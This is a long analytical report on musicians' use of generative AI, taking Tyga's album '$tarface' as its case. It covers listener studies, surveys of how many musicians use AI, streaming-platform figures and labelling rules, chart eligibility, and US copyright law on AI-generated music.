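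People may also think less of the artist without thinking less of the work. McGuire's *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation* reports three experiments and a field survey comparing people who worked with AI to people who worked with another person. Evaluations of the work didn't reliably differ, but participants judged the AI users more harshly and, in the first experiment, thought they had put in less effort. Pitchfork's news director made the same inference about Tyga.

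None of these experiments compares an artist who admits to using AI with one whom somebody else exposes. The closest is the second experiment by Carnevale's team, which involved an employee at an advertising agency. Admitting to AI use hurt the employee's reputation, and denying it was no better than saying nothing. An artist who has used AI is therefore safer staying silent, as long as nobody finds out. Being caught presumably harms an artist's reputation more than confessing, because it also raises a question about honesty, but this is a guess. Tyga's case would be hard to classify, since he confirmed the AI use himself, but after two months of speculation.

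### From a short excerpt to a Tyga album

The participants in these studies mostly heard short excerpts by unfamiliar artists, and only once. Wu and Holmes's pieces lasted a minute, and Valens asked participants to listen for at least 90 seconds. Fans may play an album for months, and He and Sun found too little research on repeated listening to say whether an AI label matters more or less over time. Fans also know Tyga's voice and history, which could make them more forgiving than strangers or more disappointed.

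The studies used older generators. The newest Suno songs in the Brazilian test date from February 2025, more than a year before *$tarface*, and Suno has since released better models. Listeners would probably be worse at detecting songs made with current models. The findings on how AI labels affect listeners should stay relevant longer, because those effects don't depend on anyone hearing a difference.

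People may also act differently from how they tell researchers they would. The Star's *Are you listening to bots?* (2025) reports that 40% of the people in Deezer's survey said they would skip AI songs, but they didn't have to act on that answer. Abel and Johnson, in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story and used real incentives to measure how much they wanted to finish it. Readers who thought AI had written the story rated it lower, but they spent as long on it and would pay as much for the ending. Friedrichsen and colleagues did find a lower willingness to pay for music. The two results conflict, perhaps because someone halfway through a story wants to know how it ends. Streaming records from before and after 6 August would be better evidence about Tyga's own listeners than any of these experiments.

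### Prejudice, or a fair interest in who made it

A defender of Tyga can argue that the effects of an AI label are prejudice. The recording doesn't change when the label does, so a listener who hears it as worse is mistaken about the sound. As Valens describes Ansani's piano experiment, people found a performance lively and confident when they saw a human play it, and mechanical when an AI seemed to play the identical audio. Dunham's team found stronger effects among people who believe that only humans can be creative, which suggests that listeners had made up their minds before they heard the music. And since listeners in the third German study slightly preferred the AI songs until they knew which ones were AI, the label may be putting people off music they would otherwise enjoy.

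The opposing argument is that people value music partly as something another person did. The philosopher Denis Dutton gave the example of a piano recording that an engineer turns out to have sped up. Listeners who admired the pianist's skill now have good reason to admire it less, even though the recording sounds the same. Listeners can admire a guitarist's skill in a solo in the same way, but not if the solo was generated.

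Music is also a form of contact between people. *Moral echoes*, a paper on how morality and humanness affect responses to music, describes research suggesting that music moves listeners partly through empathy with the people who make it. Wu and Holmes's listeners sensed less intention behind the pieces labelled "AI", and this seemed to explain much of the difference in the stories they imagined. Listeners can reasonably stop looking for an intended meaning in a musical phrase if there was none.

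Each argument explains some of the results better than the other. Hearing stiffness that isn't there is a bias, and an interest in human achievement doesn't excuse it. But Edelblum and Poe's listeners enjoyed the AI song as much as the "human" one and still held back from endorsing it, and McGuire's participants rated the work the same but the creator lower. Their reservations were about what to support and whom to credit rather than the sound, and how someone made a record is relevant to both of those decisions.

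If listeners reasonably care who or what made the music, how much they mind AI should also depend on how much of the artist's work it replaces. A generated synth line in one chorus replaces much less than a generated melody does. Valens's small study hints that listeners penalize partial use as heavily as full use. If so, their reaction would look more like prejudice.

Tyga's comparison with a magician who keeps his tricks secret is a weak defense, because a magician's audience knows there is a trick and has agreed to be fooled. Listeners who read his reported remarks to People about 1980s equipment had no reason to suspect one. Tyga also stresses that he wrote the songs and sang every vocal, which wouldn't matter if only the result counted.

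## How many musicians use AI, and what it means for paid players

Tyga also defends his use of AI by saying that it is where technology is going, which implies that many musicians already work the way he does. Since 2025, surveys by companies that sell to musicians have put the share who use AI at anywhere from 32% to 87%. Much of what the surveys counted as AI use has little in common with generating a guitar solo.

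### Why the totals differ

LANDR, which sells AI music tools and distributes songs to streaming services, reported the highest total for AI use among musicians. *New Survey Reveals How 87% of Artists Really Use AI*, by LANDR executive Rowland (2025), counted AI used for promotion as well as for making music. The lowest total came from *Music Producers & AI 2025* (2025), published by Tracklib, which licenses existing recordings for sampling.

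Three other surveys fall in between. Muse Group published *Musicians on AI Tools in Music* (2026), and the research firm Water & Music produced *Tools, Not Tricks* (2026) with Moises, a company known for its stem separator. The magazine Sound On Sound ran the third survey with funding from the audio software company Sonarworks, and Inglis (2026) summarised the results in *AI & Music Tech In 2026*.

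| Survey | Date | Who answered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowland, for LANDR | 2025 | Over 1,200 music makers from LANDR's own community | 87% |
| Muse Group | Published April 2026 | 1,200 US musicians | 70% in the last three months |
| Water & Music, with Moises | November–December 2025 | 1,525 musicians, about 80% of them Moises users or followers | 67% in the past year |
| Inglis, for Sonarworks | Published February 2026 | Almost 1,200 music creators, over 70% of them experienced professionals | About 20% regularly, and about half occasionally or as an experiment |
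| *Music Producers & AI 2025*, by Tracklib | October 2025 | 1,734 producers from Tracklib's social media following | 32% |

The survey results differ partly because the questions were worded differently. Water & Music asked about "music-related work" over 12 months, while Tracklib asked whether producers "currently" use AI in music production. A guitarist who once used a stem separator to learn a song would count as a user in the first survey but probably not in the second.

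The sponsors also have a stake in the results. LANDR and Moises sell AI tools and surveyed their own customers, who are more likely than other musicians to use such tools. Tracklib's business depends on demand for recordings by human musicians. It titled its press release *Global study reveals music producers are rejecting AI* (2025), although 45% of the respondents were neutral about AI and only 38% were against it. Inglis considers the Sonarworks sample representative because so many of the respondents are professionals. That shows they're experienced, but not that they resemble the professionals who didn't respond.

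### Generated parts are a minority use

Water & Music and Tracklib both asked AI users what they used it for. Multiplying those answers by the share of respondents who use AI at all gives rough figures for everyone surveyed in late 2025:

| Use | Water & Music | *Music Producers & AI 2025* |
|---|---|---|
| Separating stems | 47% | 24% |
| Mixing, mastering or EQ | 22% | 17% |
| Generating accompaniments or other elements | 27% | 10% |
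| Melody or chord ideas | 19% | No separate figure |
| Writing or editing lyrics | 15% | No separate figure |
| Generating whole songs | 16% | 2% |

Tracklib's press release gives the last figure as 6% of producers, but the survey lists it among the answers of people who already use AI, so it is probably about 2% of the whole sample.

The synths and solos that Tyga described belong in the third row. Between about a tenth and a quarter of these musicians had used AI in roughly that way, though some of them probably generated backing tracks only for practice. Tyga's use of AI is therefore not an oddity, but it is far less common than the headline totals suggest.

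Other surveys also found that musicians often use AI for technical work. Sonarworks' own analysis puts audio restoration at 58% and mixing assistants at 38%. Ari's Take's *New Study Reveals 87% of Producers Already Use AI Tools* breaks LANDR's total down into 79% who used AI for technical tasks such as mixing and 66% for creative ones. In Muse Group's survey, the most common use was cleaning up audio, at 54%, followed by ideas at 46% and sound generation at 40%.

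Muse Group also lists pitch correction as a use of AI, at 35%, so the 70% could include singers who had only ever tuned a vocal. Because the survey counts pitch correction as AI use, it can't be used to test Tyga's claim that AI was no different from Auto-Tune.

### From a drum loop to a whole song

For "No One Lasts Forever", the closing song on Charli XCX's July 2026 album *Music, Fashion, Film*, producers A. G. Cook and Finn Keane applied AI to sounds they had recorded themselves. MusicRadar's *We were running around the studio with as many things plugged in* describes how they recorded fragments of detuned guitars, processed synths and old drum machines, looking for the ugliest sounds they could get. Cook then loaded the recordings into Concatenator, an add-on for recording software that uses machine learning to sort sounds by pitch, tone and loudness.

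When Cook plays other audio into Concatenator, the plugin rebuilds it from the tiny fragments in his collection that match it best. He made a drum loop from nearly everything he and Keane had recorded that day, picking some of the regions himself and leaving others to chance. A survey would count Cook as an AI user, just like someone who typed in a request for a drum loop, even though he and Keane had made the source recordings.

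Luke Steele, the singer of the Australian electronic act Empire of the Sun, was much vaguer. Stereogum's *Empire Of The Sun Singer Says “Of Course” He Uses AI* (2026) quotes him calling AI "a really smart guitar pedal" in an August interview. A pedal alters what a guitarist plays, so the comparison would suit Concatenator better than a program that returns a finished solo. But Steele didn't name a program or describe a song. Fu (2026), in *Empire of the Sun’s Luke Steele Says AI Can “Empower Artists”*, took him to mean AI-assisted studio tools, which is a reasonable guess.

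The broadest claims come from Harvey Mason Jr., a songwriter and producer who runs the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys. Music Business Worldwide's *Harvey Mason jr. on AI, Grammy eligibility* quotes him saying on 29 January 2026, "I've seen AI in every studio, in every session." By June he was calling it "omnipresent" in music production, according to The Verge's *AI is blowing up music. How should the Grammys handle it?* (2026).

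Harvey Mason Jr. describes a range of uses. mxdwn's *Grammys CEO Harvey Mason Jr. Clarifies Recording Academy’s Stance On AI* (2025) lists lyrics, melody suggestions and demo ideas. In the NPR interview on Interlochen Public Radio, Pitchfork's Alex Suskind said Mason had been in pop and R&B sessions where people used AI to fill out drum loops, replicate verses and choruses in other parts of a song, and even replicate music entirely.

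Mason's "every session" may be consistent with Tracklib's 32%, because a session counts if anyone in the room uses AI. If five people work on a song and each has a 32% chance of being an AI user, the chance that at least one of them uses AI is 1 − 0.68⁵, or about 85%. Mason also works in pop and R&B at a high level, where people may adopt new tools sooner, and "some form of AI" could mean just a stem separator. His description of his own sessions may therefore be accurate even if most musicians don't use AI, let alone generate parts with it.

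### People who hide it, and people who never knew

Suskind told NPR that many artists won't go on record about using AI, and Mason suspects that some Grammy entrants don't disclose it. In the Sonarworks survey, only 6% said they would prefer to conceal their use. The true share could well be higher, since people who want to hide their AI use from listeners may not admit that in a survey.

Some people underreport their use of AI without meaning to. Fenix Flexin said he hadn't known about the app until the mix of "Rubberz". If so, he would have truthfully told a surveyor in the spring that he had never used it. A producer may not know that a noise-removal plugin relies on a neural network.

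Other errors push the figures up. Enthusiasts are more likely to take a survey about AI, and a person who tried Suno once counts the same in a yearly total as one who uses it every day. Anecdotes are skewed too, because the musicians who talk about AI tend to be those who like it or have been caught using it. Adding a few points for secrecy therefore won't correct the totals, and the true share of musicians who generate parts could be higher or lower than the figures in the table.

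### Half the uploads, a sliver of the listening

Streaming services count only fully generated tracks. Deezer has the longest public record. The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) puts the AI share of daily uploads at roughly 10% in January 2025 and 18% that April. Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily* reports 60,000 AI tracks a day (39%) in January 2026 and nearly 75,000 (44%) in April.

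The number of AI tracks uploaded to Deezer reached 90,000 a day in June 2026, according to the company's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). Deezer's notes to the announcement say AI tracks made up more than half of uploads only on peak days, though The Next Web reports that share for the whole month.

If 60,000 generated tracks a day were 39% of uploads in January 2026, about 94,000 other tracks arrived each day. The same calculation gives about 95,000 for April, and about 90,000 at an even split in June. The generated tracks seem to have added to the usual supply of music rather than replacing it, though some of the other tracks were probably AI-assisted.

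People play very little fully AI-generated music. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, October 2026) puts it at 1–3% of streams on Deezer. In April 2026, Apple Music executive Oliver Schusser said that more than a third of the music the service receives is "100% AI", but that this music makes up less than 0.5% of usage, according to TechRadar's *'Every label in the world is delivering AI'*. In an open letter of 20 May, Apple put it at "significantly less than 1%" of plays, according to Music In Africa's *Apple Music outlines AI measures in industry letter*.

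The upload share counts only new songs, while the listening share covers everything in the catalogue, including decades of hits. Most uploaders also have no audience waiting for their songs, and generating another one costs almost nothing. Chaoszine, citing a *Billboard* story from November, puts Suno's output at seven million songs a day, so Deezer's 90,000 would be little more than 1% of that.

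Deezer also reduces listening to the AI tracks it detects by leaving them out of recommendations and editorial playlists. Its low figure therefore partly reflects this policy and doesn't show what people would play if Deezer treated all tracks alike.

Much of the listening to AI-generated music is fake. Fraudsters upload songs and collect royalties by having software play them. Deezer classed up to 85% of the streams of fully generated tracks in 2025 as fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. At the 85% rate, genuine plays of generated music would be about 0.15–0.45% of all streams. 9to5Mac reports that Apple removes an AI song when most of its plays are manipulated, so the upload count can include songs that are later removed.

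AI-generated music can reach many people even if it makes up a small share of listening. Deezer reported on 17 November 2026 that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. If one song in 200 were AI-generated, a collection of about 170 randomly chosen songs would have a 57% chance of containing one.

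None of these counts covers the way Tyga says he works. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters in November that AI-assisted tracks remain harder to detect, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026). If Tyga sang every song over a partly generated backing, Deezer probably treats *$tarface* as ordinary music.

### Where it is going

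Tyga's claim is about a trend, but most of the surveys cover only one point in time. LANDR's total from 2025 is higher than Muse Group's from 2026, but the two companies surveyed different people, so the difference doesn't show that AI use is falling.

Deezer's upload counts can be compared over time. They rose steeply until June 2026, but the October figure was still nearly 90,000 a day, so the rise may have paused. The counts are better evidence of how cheap it has become to make and upload a song than of what established artists do in the studio.

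In the Moises survey, 64% of professional musicians who already used AI planned to use it more over the next year, and only 3% planned to use it less. Just 3.6% of respondents to the Sonarworks survey thought AI was a passing fad. Most respondents expected it to support human producers, and only 9% foresaw full automation.

Some evidence points the other way. Muse Group found that the youngest musicians were the least likely to report recent AI use, at about 46%. In polls Ipsos conducted for Deezer, the share of Americans who expect AI to play a significant role in making music fell from 62% in 2025 to 51% in 2026.

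Tyga is right if he means that AI tools are becoming ordinary studio equipment, especially for technical tasks. The evidence is weaker that musicians commonly use AI to generate solos and synth parts, and weaker still that professional artists use it to generate whole songs. In Tracklib's survey, 57% of producers favored AI for tasks like stem separation and mastering, and 82% opposed generating full songs from a prompt.

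### What a generated solo replaces

Whether a generated part costs anyone money depends on what the producer would have done without AI. Tyga wanted a guitar solo in a hurry. If his team would have hired a session guitarist, that guitarist lost a fee. If they would have sampled an old record, its owners lost a licence payment.

An '80s synth part is less likely to have cost anyone a fee. Without AI, a producer could have played the line with a preset (a ready-made sound) on a software synthesizer the team already owned, or the team might have left the part out. The hurry Tyga described makes a lost booking slightly more plausible for the solo, because it suggests the song needed a solo. In the published quotations, he doesn't say what he would have done without AI.

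The same uncertainty applies to amateurs. In quotes LANDR published from its survey, one respondent uses AI "as if it was a band of session musicians", and another uses a generated voice to avoid "having to get someone else to sing." If neither could have afforded a band or a singer, no one lost paid work, whereas a professional with a recording budget who said the same would be replacing someone they would otherwise have hired.

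In the Moises survey, about 20% of AI users, or 13% of all respondents, said AI had reduced what they spent on studio time or session musicians in the past year. Each saving is income that a studio or player didn't get, unless the money went to other musicians. The question combined studio time with session musicians and didn't cover the amounts saved. Twice as many AI users had generated accompaniments, which suggests that much of that material didn't replace anything they would have paid for.

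Water & Music also asked 983 people who earn money from music how AI had affected their income over the past 12 months. Income had risen for 26%, stayed the same for 56% and fallen for fewer than 4%. Water & Music concludes that "the feared collapse hasn't materialized", which is fair for the people it surveyed.

The respondents came mostly from the mailing list and apps of an AI company, where a guitarist who had stopped getting calls for work would have little reason to be. Their answers are also impressions rather than financial records. The overall figures could miss heavy losses in a small group. If 5% of the respondents lived mainly on session work and half of them had lost income because of AI, that would be a disaster for session players but would add only 2.5 percentage points to the "decreased" column. The report gives no separate income figure for session players.

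The larger numbers in this debate are forecasts or opinions. Deezer cites a study by CISAC, an international body of authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy. The study estimates that nearly 25% of creators' revenues, or as much as €4 billion, will be at risk by 2028. This is a forecast of revenue that could be lost, and it is a poor guide for session players, who usually work for a fee. In Deezer's November 2026 poll, 69% of people thought fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods, but the poll didn't measure lost work.

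The risk to paid players probably varies by style. Two-thirds of Sonarworks' respondents thought AI could readily generate mainstream pop and electronic dance music. They considered rap much safer because it depends heavily on the performer. Tyga moved from rap to synth-pop, a style in which his fellow professionals expect backing musicians to be easier to replace.

### A producer's claim against Ye

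AI production can also create work. In August 2026 an anonymous producer sued Ye in Los Angeles, alleging that he did AI vocal work on the albums *Vultures 2* and *Bully* and was never paid. According to Effingham Radio, he says Ye's side hired him in an emergency two days before *Vultures 2* came out in 2024. He says he built at least 13 custom voice models, generated more than 400 vocal recordings and used his own voice as source material. By his account, the results appear on five tracks of *Vultures 2*, and he began similar work on *Bully* in October 2024.

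Mealey's (2026), in *Music Producer Sues Kanye West For Unpaid AI Work On 2 Albums*, reports that the suit also names two of Ye's companies and 20 unidentified defendants. The producer says they never gave him a written contract, and he relies partly on city and state laws that protect freelancers. According to mxdwn, he also complains that streaming services don't list him in the production credits, and his claim is for at least $110,000. The Fader puts it at $220,000. Because that is exactly double, it may include damages on top of the unpaid fees, but neither outlet explains the difference.

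The suit was new when Mealey's reported on it on 11 August, and its allegations had not gone to trial. Days before *Bully*'s online release in March, Ye announced that the album would contain no AI, according to MusicRadar's *Producer claims Kanye did use AI on Bully*. If the allegations are true, they contradict that announcement.

According to mxdwn, the producer's job was to model Ye's own voice. If so, AI mainly saved Ye from singing, and no other vocalist lost a booking to it. The work took the producer hundreds of attempts, many of them presumably discarded. He describes skilled studio labour, and a session guitarist could have made the same complaint about missing pay and credit long before generative AI.

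## What credits, streaming labels and copyright law require

The producer suing Ye complains that streaming services don't list him in the credits. No outlet appears to have published full credits for *$tarface*, which would name the people who made the instrumental tracks and therefore know what AI supplied. Apple's artist page describes the album's sound and story without naming a writer or producer, but services normally put credits on the album's own listing.

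Even complete credits might not mention AI, because they exist mainly to name people and divide money among them, and an AI program isn't owed a share. If a producer generated a melody with AI and Tyga re-sang it, the credits would probably list one or both of them as writers.

### Who keeps the records

The most useful documents would be the session files that recording software saves as a team works. They keep takes, edits and imported sounds on separate tracks. A session usually stores the notes a producer plays on a software synthesizer, but a generated riff would appear only as finished audio, perhaps with the generator's name still in the file name, as on "Rubberz".

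Nobody has to publish or even keep these files. The law firm Venable (2026) argues that music software should help users preserve evidence of their own contribution, because authorship, credit and professional credibility can depend on it. Tyga has the same reason to keep his files, since dated vocal takes and early drafts of the lyrics would support his account far better than another interview.

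A label or distributor describes each song to the streaming services when it delivers the audio, and whoever claims the copyright can register it with the U.S. Copyright Office. None of the coverage of *$tarface* reports an AI label on any service or a copyright registration, though the Office's public catalogue could contain a registration that no journalist has noticed.

A missing AI label would be weak evidence that a song had no AI-generated parts. When the album came out, Spotify and Apple Music left it to the artist's side to disclose AI use, while Deezer and Tidal labelled only tracks they judged wholly AI-generated.

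### How a label declares AI use

Labels and distributors deliver each song with a data file that lists its title, performers, writers and other details. DDEX, a music-industry standards body, sets a common format for these files and now has a standard for disclosing AI in the credits. The sender can specify which part AI supplied, such as the vocals or an instrument, instead of labelling the whole song AI or human. Venable favours this kind of disclosure because a yes-or-no label is too crude for music made in layers.

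Spotify said in September 2025 that it would support the standard, and it began testing AI credits in April 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules* notes that the credits appear only if the artist chooses to disclose AI use. TechYes' *Spotify starts rolling out its voluntary AI labels*, apparently a copy of an item from The Verge, describes an example credit that lists the synthesizer track as created by generative AI. Credits like that would show which songs on *$tarface* have generated synths, which Tyga hasn't said, but not how many bars each part lasts.

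The system also relies on labels knowing when AI was used. Apple Music's Oliver Schusser said labels everywhere deliver AI music but "might not know about it", according to The Next Web's *Apple Music will label AI songs*. If a producer generated a bass line with AI and didn't mention it, Empire couldn't have declared it.

### Two industry labels, and the trouble with synth-pop

On 10 July, three weeks before *$tarface* came out, a group of music organisations announced voluntary labels for individual tracks. The group included IFPI, which represents record companies worldwide, and the RIAA, an American trade body. IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026) defines an "AI-Generated" recording as one in which generative AI made all or the primary portion of the creative elements. In an "AI-Assisted" recording, humans did most of the work,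 including performing "the lead vocal and primary instruments", and AI supplied some expressive elements.

That condition is awkward for *$tarface* because synths may well be the primary instruments on a synth-pop song. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Music Is Already Here* gives AI-made lead vocals and key instrumental performances as examples of what makes a recording "AI-Generated". A song with a generated main riff could therefore get the stronger label even if Tyga sang every word, while one with a single generated guitar solo over human-played synths would probably get the weaker label.

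The industry labels don't yet cover lyrics or composition. If a program composed a whole song and people then re-recorded all of it, the track would need no label.

### The rules at four streaming services

| Service | What triggers a label | Who decides | Effect on payment | Effect on recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify (songs) | AI use that the artist chooses to credit | The artist, through a label or distributor | None announced | None |
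| Spotify (artist profiles) | A profile that presents an AI-generated person | The artist or Spotify's reviewers | None announced | Left out by default |
| Apple Music | AI made a "material portion" of the content | The label or distributor | None announced | None announced |
| Deezer | A fully AI-generated track | Deezer's detector | No royalties for streams it considers fraudulent | Left out |
| Tidal | A wholly AI-generated track | Tidal, using detection | No royalties | None announced |

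Spotify's "AI Persona" badge wouldn't apply to Tyga's alter ego, $tarface, because he is a well-known man in costume. Spotify announced in August that the badge would appear from mid-September on profiles with photorealistic AI-generated identities, and said it was not about how the music was made. The Fader reports that Spotify says it won't downrank a track for using AI.

Apple's rule comes closest to covering the album as Tyga describes it. Apple introduced voluntary AI tags in March, then told its industry partners on 20 August that they would have to use them wherever AI created a material portion of the content. Listeners will see a "Made With AI" label on tagged content. Complete Music Update (2026) quotes softer wording from an Apple email, "we ask that they tag it as such", and The Next Web notes that Apple has not specified a penalty for omitting a tag.

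Apple hasn't set a threshold for "material" either. On an ordinary reading, a generated riff that runs through a song would count, but a two-second fill wouldn't. Apple's tags also cover composition, so a generated melody that Tyga re-sang could need a tag even though the industry labels wouldn't cover it. In August Apple gave no start date for the requirement, and it's unclear whether Empire would have to add tags to an album it delivered in July.

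Tidal, like Deezer, would probably treat the songs as ordinary music if Tyga did all the singing. Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties* reports that Tidal stopped paying for wholly AI-generated tracks on 29 June and planned to start tagging them on 15 July. Tidal intends to extend the tag to "substantially" AI-generated music as its detection improves. The tag could then apply to a real vocal over a generated backing, but the royalty rule mentions only wholly generated music. Tidal acknowledges a debate over whether tracks from properly licensed models should earn royalties.

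Some evidence suggests that listeners want labels. In a 2025 Ipsos survey for Deezer, 80% of respondents wanted fully AI-generated music to be clearly labelled, but they gave up nothing by saying yes, and the question didn't cover a song with one generated solo. Spotify says listeners have told it they dislike finding out that an artist who seemed human is AI-generated, but its announcement gives no figures. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) cites a study by the data company Luminate, but that study measured interest in AI music, not whether people want it labelled.

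### Charts and Grammys

AI-generated music can still chart in the United States. On 25 August 2026, *Billboard* committed to identifying the songs on its charts that use AI, but it set no eligibility rule, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Luminate launches AI music identification framework*. Stereogum's *Australia Bans AI-Generated Songs From Music Charts* reported the same day that *Billboard* would only label AI-generated music.

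*Billboard* has used Deezer's detector to check chart songs. Luminate, which supplies *Billboard*'s chart data, is adding an "AI Generated" flag for songs it confirms as fully AI-created. By Tyga's account, none of his songs would get the flag. Luminate warns that a song without the flag isn't necessarily human-made, because it hasn't screened its whole database.

Record companies want a stricter rule. On 29 July the three major labels and several independents proposed that charts accept AI-assisted recordings but reject those generated entirely by AI. According to Complete Music Update's *Record labels come together to propose rules* (2026), for an AI-assisted recording to qualify, the artist must declare the AI use, the release must obey the AI platform's terms, and the tools must be "properly authorised and lawful".

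Under that last condition, which program Tyga's team used would matter as much as how much it generated. One short solo from an unlicensed generator could disqualify a song that people otherwise wrote and performed. Complete Music Update doubts that anyone can enforce the condition without making artists list their tools. Empire is not among the supporters the publication names.

IFPI began applying the principles to its own charts the next day, and Australia's chart company, ARIA, followed in August. ARIA now accepts a recording that uses generative AI only if it is "substantially human made" and raises no concerns about manipulated streams or chart positions (ARIA, 2026). It can remove a song retrospectively and take back awards. Artists can contest an exclusion by submitting evidence, so they have a reason to keep their session files.

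ARIA uses the industry's July definitions, so its rules are also hard to apply to synth-pop. RouteNote's *Can AI-Generated Music Enter the Charts?* repeats ARIA's example that a generated lead vocal disqualifies a song, while generated backing vocals behind a human lead may not. TechRepublic's *ARIA Bans Fully AI-Generated Songs From Australian Music Charts* also lists a "key instrumental performance" among the elements that AI must not create. Tyga's vocals would meet the lead vocal requirement, but a song might still be disqualified if AI generated its main riff.

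The case that prompted ARIA's rule also shows why an artist might not want to disclose AI use. A cover of "Like a Prayer" by the Australian DJ Josh Fawaz reached number 2 on ARIA's chart of Australian singles in May. After Fawaz updated the credits to disclose AI-generated vocals and drums, ARIA said the track didn't meet the new requirements "based on information provided by the artist". People had already been asking about the song, so ARIA might have reached the same decision without his disclosure, but it would have needed a detector or a witness to establish that he had used AI.

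Under a rule the Recording Academy announced in 2023, only human creators can win Grammys, and their contribution must be meaningful and relevant to the award category. A singer could therefore compete for a performance award with an AI-generated backing track, while a songwriting award requires human writing. By Tyga's account, *$tarface* would pass both tests. The Academy revises its rules every year, so details may differ for the next awards. It also backed the streaming labels announced in July, but IFPI's announcement doesn't make them a condition of Grammy entry.

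### The human authorship rule

A recorded song can have two US copyrights, both of which require a human author. One covers the musical work (the tune, accompanying music and any lyrics), and the other covers the sound recording (the particular performance and production).

The leading case on that requirement is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler built a program called the Creativity Machine and tried to register the copyright in a picture it had made on its own (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The Copyright Office refused. In 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal, holding that works created entirely by autonomous AI can't have copyright, according to Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter*.

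The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it. The justices could still take up the question in another case, according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026).

*Thaler* settles little about *$tarface* because Thaler named the machine as the author, whereas Tyga names himself. The harder question is how much of a work made partly with AI the human owns, which the U.S. Copyright Office addressed in a January 2025 report. Copyright can protect generated output only where a human "has determined sufficient expressive elements", according to the Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025).

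The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that the rule applies to portions of a work as well as to whole works, and that the Copyright Office doesn't consider text prompts alone enough for copyright protection. The Office's report gives the example of a prompt for a picture of a cat. According to Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the picture followed the prompt, but the program supplied much that the prompt hadn't specified, including the cat's pose and expression and an out-of-place human hand. The Office also rejected the argument that repeatedly revising a prompt is enough.

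A prompt for "a bright 1980s synth riff in A minor" has the same weakness, since it leaves nearly every note to the program.

People can still own much of a work that contains AI-generated material. In the report, the consultancy ML Strategies lists three things copyright can cover: human work that remains perceptible in the output, a creative selection or arrangement of generated material, and creative changes that a person makes afterwards. An author who uses AI merely to assist doesn't lose protection, according to Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability*.

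The report is the Copyright Office's interpretation of the law, and a court may disagree with it. The main case that could test it is *Allen v. Perlmutter*, in Colorado. Jason Allen made a picture with the image generator Midjourney, refining it through more than 600 prompts, and it won first place at the Colorado State Fair. He sued after the Office refused to register the picture.

Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* reports that Allen compares the software to a camera, citing an old Supreme Court case that gave photographers copyright. His argument resembles Tyga's about Auto-Tune and has a similar weakness. A photographer chooses the subject, angle and light of a shot, but someone who writes 600 prompts may still leave the program to draw the figures.

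On 16 January 2026, the government asked the court to rule in its favour, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The case was still pending on 28 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and no ruling appears to have followed. If Allen wins, a producer who spent days refining prompts for a solo would have a much better claim to own that solo.

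### The album, part by part

No court has ruled on *$tarface*. The analysis below applies the Copyright Office's reading of the law to the album, which Tyga says combines his own writing and singing with some AI-generated synths and solos.

The lyrics are the easiest part to assess. If Tyga wrote them, alone or with others, copyright protects them, and would even if a program had sung them, because his words would remain perceptible in the output.

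Whether copyright protects the melodies depends on what Tyga meant by "writing". It protects a tune that he or another person composed. If a generator composed the tune and he re-sang it, the tune has no human author, except where he changed it enough to count as an author. Another singer could then put new words to that tune without his permission.

Copyright protects Tyga's vocals as part of the sound recording because a person performed them, whoever wrote the notes. Auto-Tune or a vocoder wouldn't change that, because both alter a performance that already has an author.

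A synth line that a program generated from a text prompt probably has no copyright in either its notes or its sound. The producer's own work before or after generating it could change that. If she spliced together halves of two riffs and rewrote the ending, she could claim copyright in those changes. If she played a riff herself and had the program turn it into a glossier synth, the notes would still be hers.

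The same rule applies to a generated guitar solo, unless a musician replayed it for the album. Copyright would then protect the new recording because a human performed it, but anyone could still use the notes, except any the musician changed.

Finally, the team can claim copyright in how it selected and arranged the voice, the generated parts and everything else in a song. This protects only the combination, so copying all of "Freezing" would infringe it, but copying only a generated riff probably wouldn't.

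In practice, copying only the AI-generated parts would still be risky, because Tyga hasn't said which sounds came from AI. A producer who wants to reuse a synth line from the album can't know whether a program or a keyboard player made it, and one who guesses wrong infringes a copyright. Tyga's vagueness, whatever the reason for it, discourages copying that a detailed list of the generated parts would make safe.

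### If a program made the whole backing

The copyright would cover much less of the music if an AI generator had supplied complete backing tracks, because most of the instrumental would then have the same legal status as the synth line above.

| Part of a song | As Tyga describes it | If a program made the whole backing | If it also composed the melody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyrics he wrote | Protected | Protected | Protected |
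| Melody | Protected if people composed it | Protected if people composed it | Only human changes protected |
| Recording of his voice | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Synths and solos | Generated ones unprotected, apart from human edits | Unprotected, apart from human edits | Unprotected, apart from human edits |
| Drums, bass and other backing | Protected if people made them | Unprotected, apart from human edits | Unprotected, apart from human edits |
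| Selection and arrangement | Protected | Narrower protection, for how the team edited the backing and added the voice | Narrower still |

Uploading a copy of the finished song would infringe copyright in every case, because it would include Tyga's voice and words. Another rapper would need permission to record over the instrumental alone if people made most of it, but might not if a program made all of it and the team barely edited it.

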